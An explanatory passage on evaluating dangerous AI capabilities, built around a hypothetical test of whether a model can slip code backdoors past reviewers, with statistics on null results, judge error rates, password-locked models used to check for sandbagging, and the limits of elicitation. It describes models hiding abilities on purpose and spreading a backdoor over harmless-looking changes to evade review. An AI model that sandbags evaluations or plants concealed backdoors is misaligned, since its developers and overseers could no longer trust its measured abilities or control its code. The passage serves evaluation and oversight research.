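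Anthropic's policy requires a new risk report every three to six months. The company must also publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Only new models trigger these extra analyses, so if someone found a better way to elicit capabilities from an old model, the finding would presumably not appear until the next regular report.

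Repeating a test helps only if the evaluator runs it properly. In an April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think the errors posed significant risks with that model, but said the same standard of rigour wouldn't be enough for more capable ones.

### A null result under examination

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could slip a *backdoor*, a hidden way into a program, past the people who review a company's code. She asks it for 300 software updates, each with a backdoor. Another model judges whether each backdoor would work and escape notice. In earlier trials, this judge accepted 80% of successful attempts and 2% of failed ones. It now accepts six of the 300, the average number it would accept if every attempt failed. She reports no sign of the ability.

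An assessor should ask whether the task was close enough to real use. The updates were short, but in real use the model might work on a large program for weeks and spread a backdoor over several changes that each look harmless. Failure at the short task may be weak evidence about the long one. The assessor should also find out how the attempts failed. If the model refused 100 of the requests, and another 50 updates didn't run because a software library was missing, only the remaining 150 attempts tested its skill at hiding backdoors.

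Even if all 300 attempts were sound, they might be too few. With a perfect check, 300 failures don't rule out a success rate of 1%, because a model with that rate would fail every time with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At that rate, someone else who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that a misuser with N attempts has no more than a 5% chance of success, the evaluator needs about 58 × N attempts, all failures. Her 300 would cover a misuser with five attempts. That may be enough if the company would dismiss anyone it caught, but not if the attacker can keep trying unnoticed.

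The judge's mistakes weaken the result further. Given its error rates, six acceptances are consistent with a success rate of up to about 2.5%. If its false acceptance rate on these updates is 0.5% instead of 2%, the limit rises to about 4.3%, because more of the six could be real successes. An expert could read the six updates to determine how many are. If all six turned out to be failures, the limit would fall to about 1.2%, still above 1% because the judge misses a fifth of the successes.

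If the evaluator also used the judge to train the model, a failure to improve would be weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. At a success rate of 0.5%, only about 17% of the attempts the judge rewarded would be real successes.

All these figures describe one way of asking, so the assessor also needs to know whether the method can find an ability that a model is hiding. To test this, the evaluator might train ten copies of a model to write good backdoors only when the prompt contains a password, then run her procedure without the password. If it recovered the skill in nine copies, and the assessor had started with a 30% suspicion that the real model was hiding the skill, the failure on that model would reduce the suspicion to about 4%. With only ten copies, though, a method that worked just 61% of the time could plausibly recover nine, and that would leave the suspicion at 14%.

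The calculation also assumes that the planted ability is about as hard to find as a natural one would be. Developers deliberately build the models in such tests to underperform, and Clymer warns that a model that came to sandbag on its own might do it differently. He thinks trying a few very different kinds of planted underperformance would do much to address this concern.

Finally, the assessor can check whether stronger elicitors get better results. Suppose the original evaluator gets a working backdoor, noticeable or not, in 20% of updates, a security expert gets one in 35%, and an expert with an AI agent gets one in 60%. The model's limit is higher than the first result suggested and may be higher than the last. Results of 34%, 35% and 35% would be better evidence that the limit is near 35%, although strong agents sometimes elicit much less than a model can do.

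Neither planting abilities nor trying stronger elicitors can reveal an ability that no one can yet elicit. To plant an ability, an evaluator needs a model that already shows it. If no model has ever written a backdoor that fools the best reviewers, she can't plant that skill and can show only that her method recovers easier ones. She can also compare only elicitors who exist. Before chain-of-thought prompting, for example, novices and experts might have got nearly the same score from GPT-3 on word problems and all underestimated the model's ability.

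If the assessor is worried about human misuse, this blind spot may be acceptable for a while, because misusers don't have the missing method either. The developer can test again when methods improve, provided it still controls the model. But a model acting on its own might use an ability that nobody knows how to elicit. To rule out harm in that case, the assessor needs evidence that doesn't depend on elicitation, such as proof that the developer limits which code the model can change and checks those changes in ways the model can't influence.
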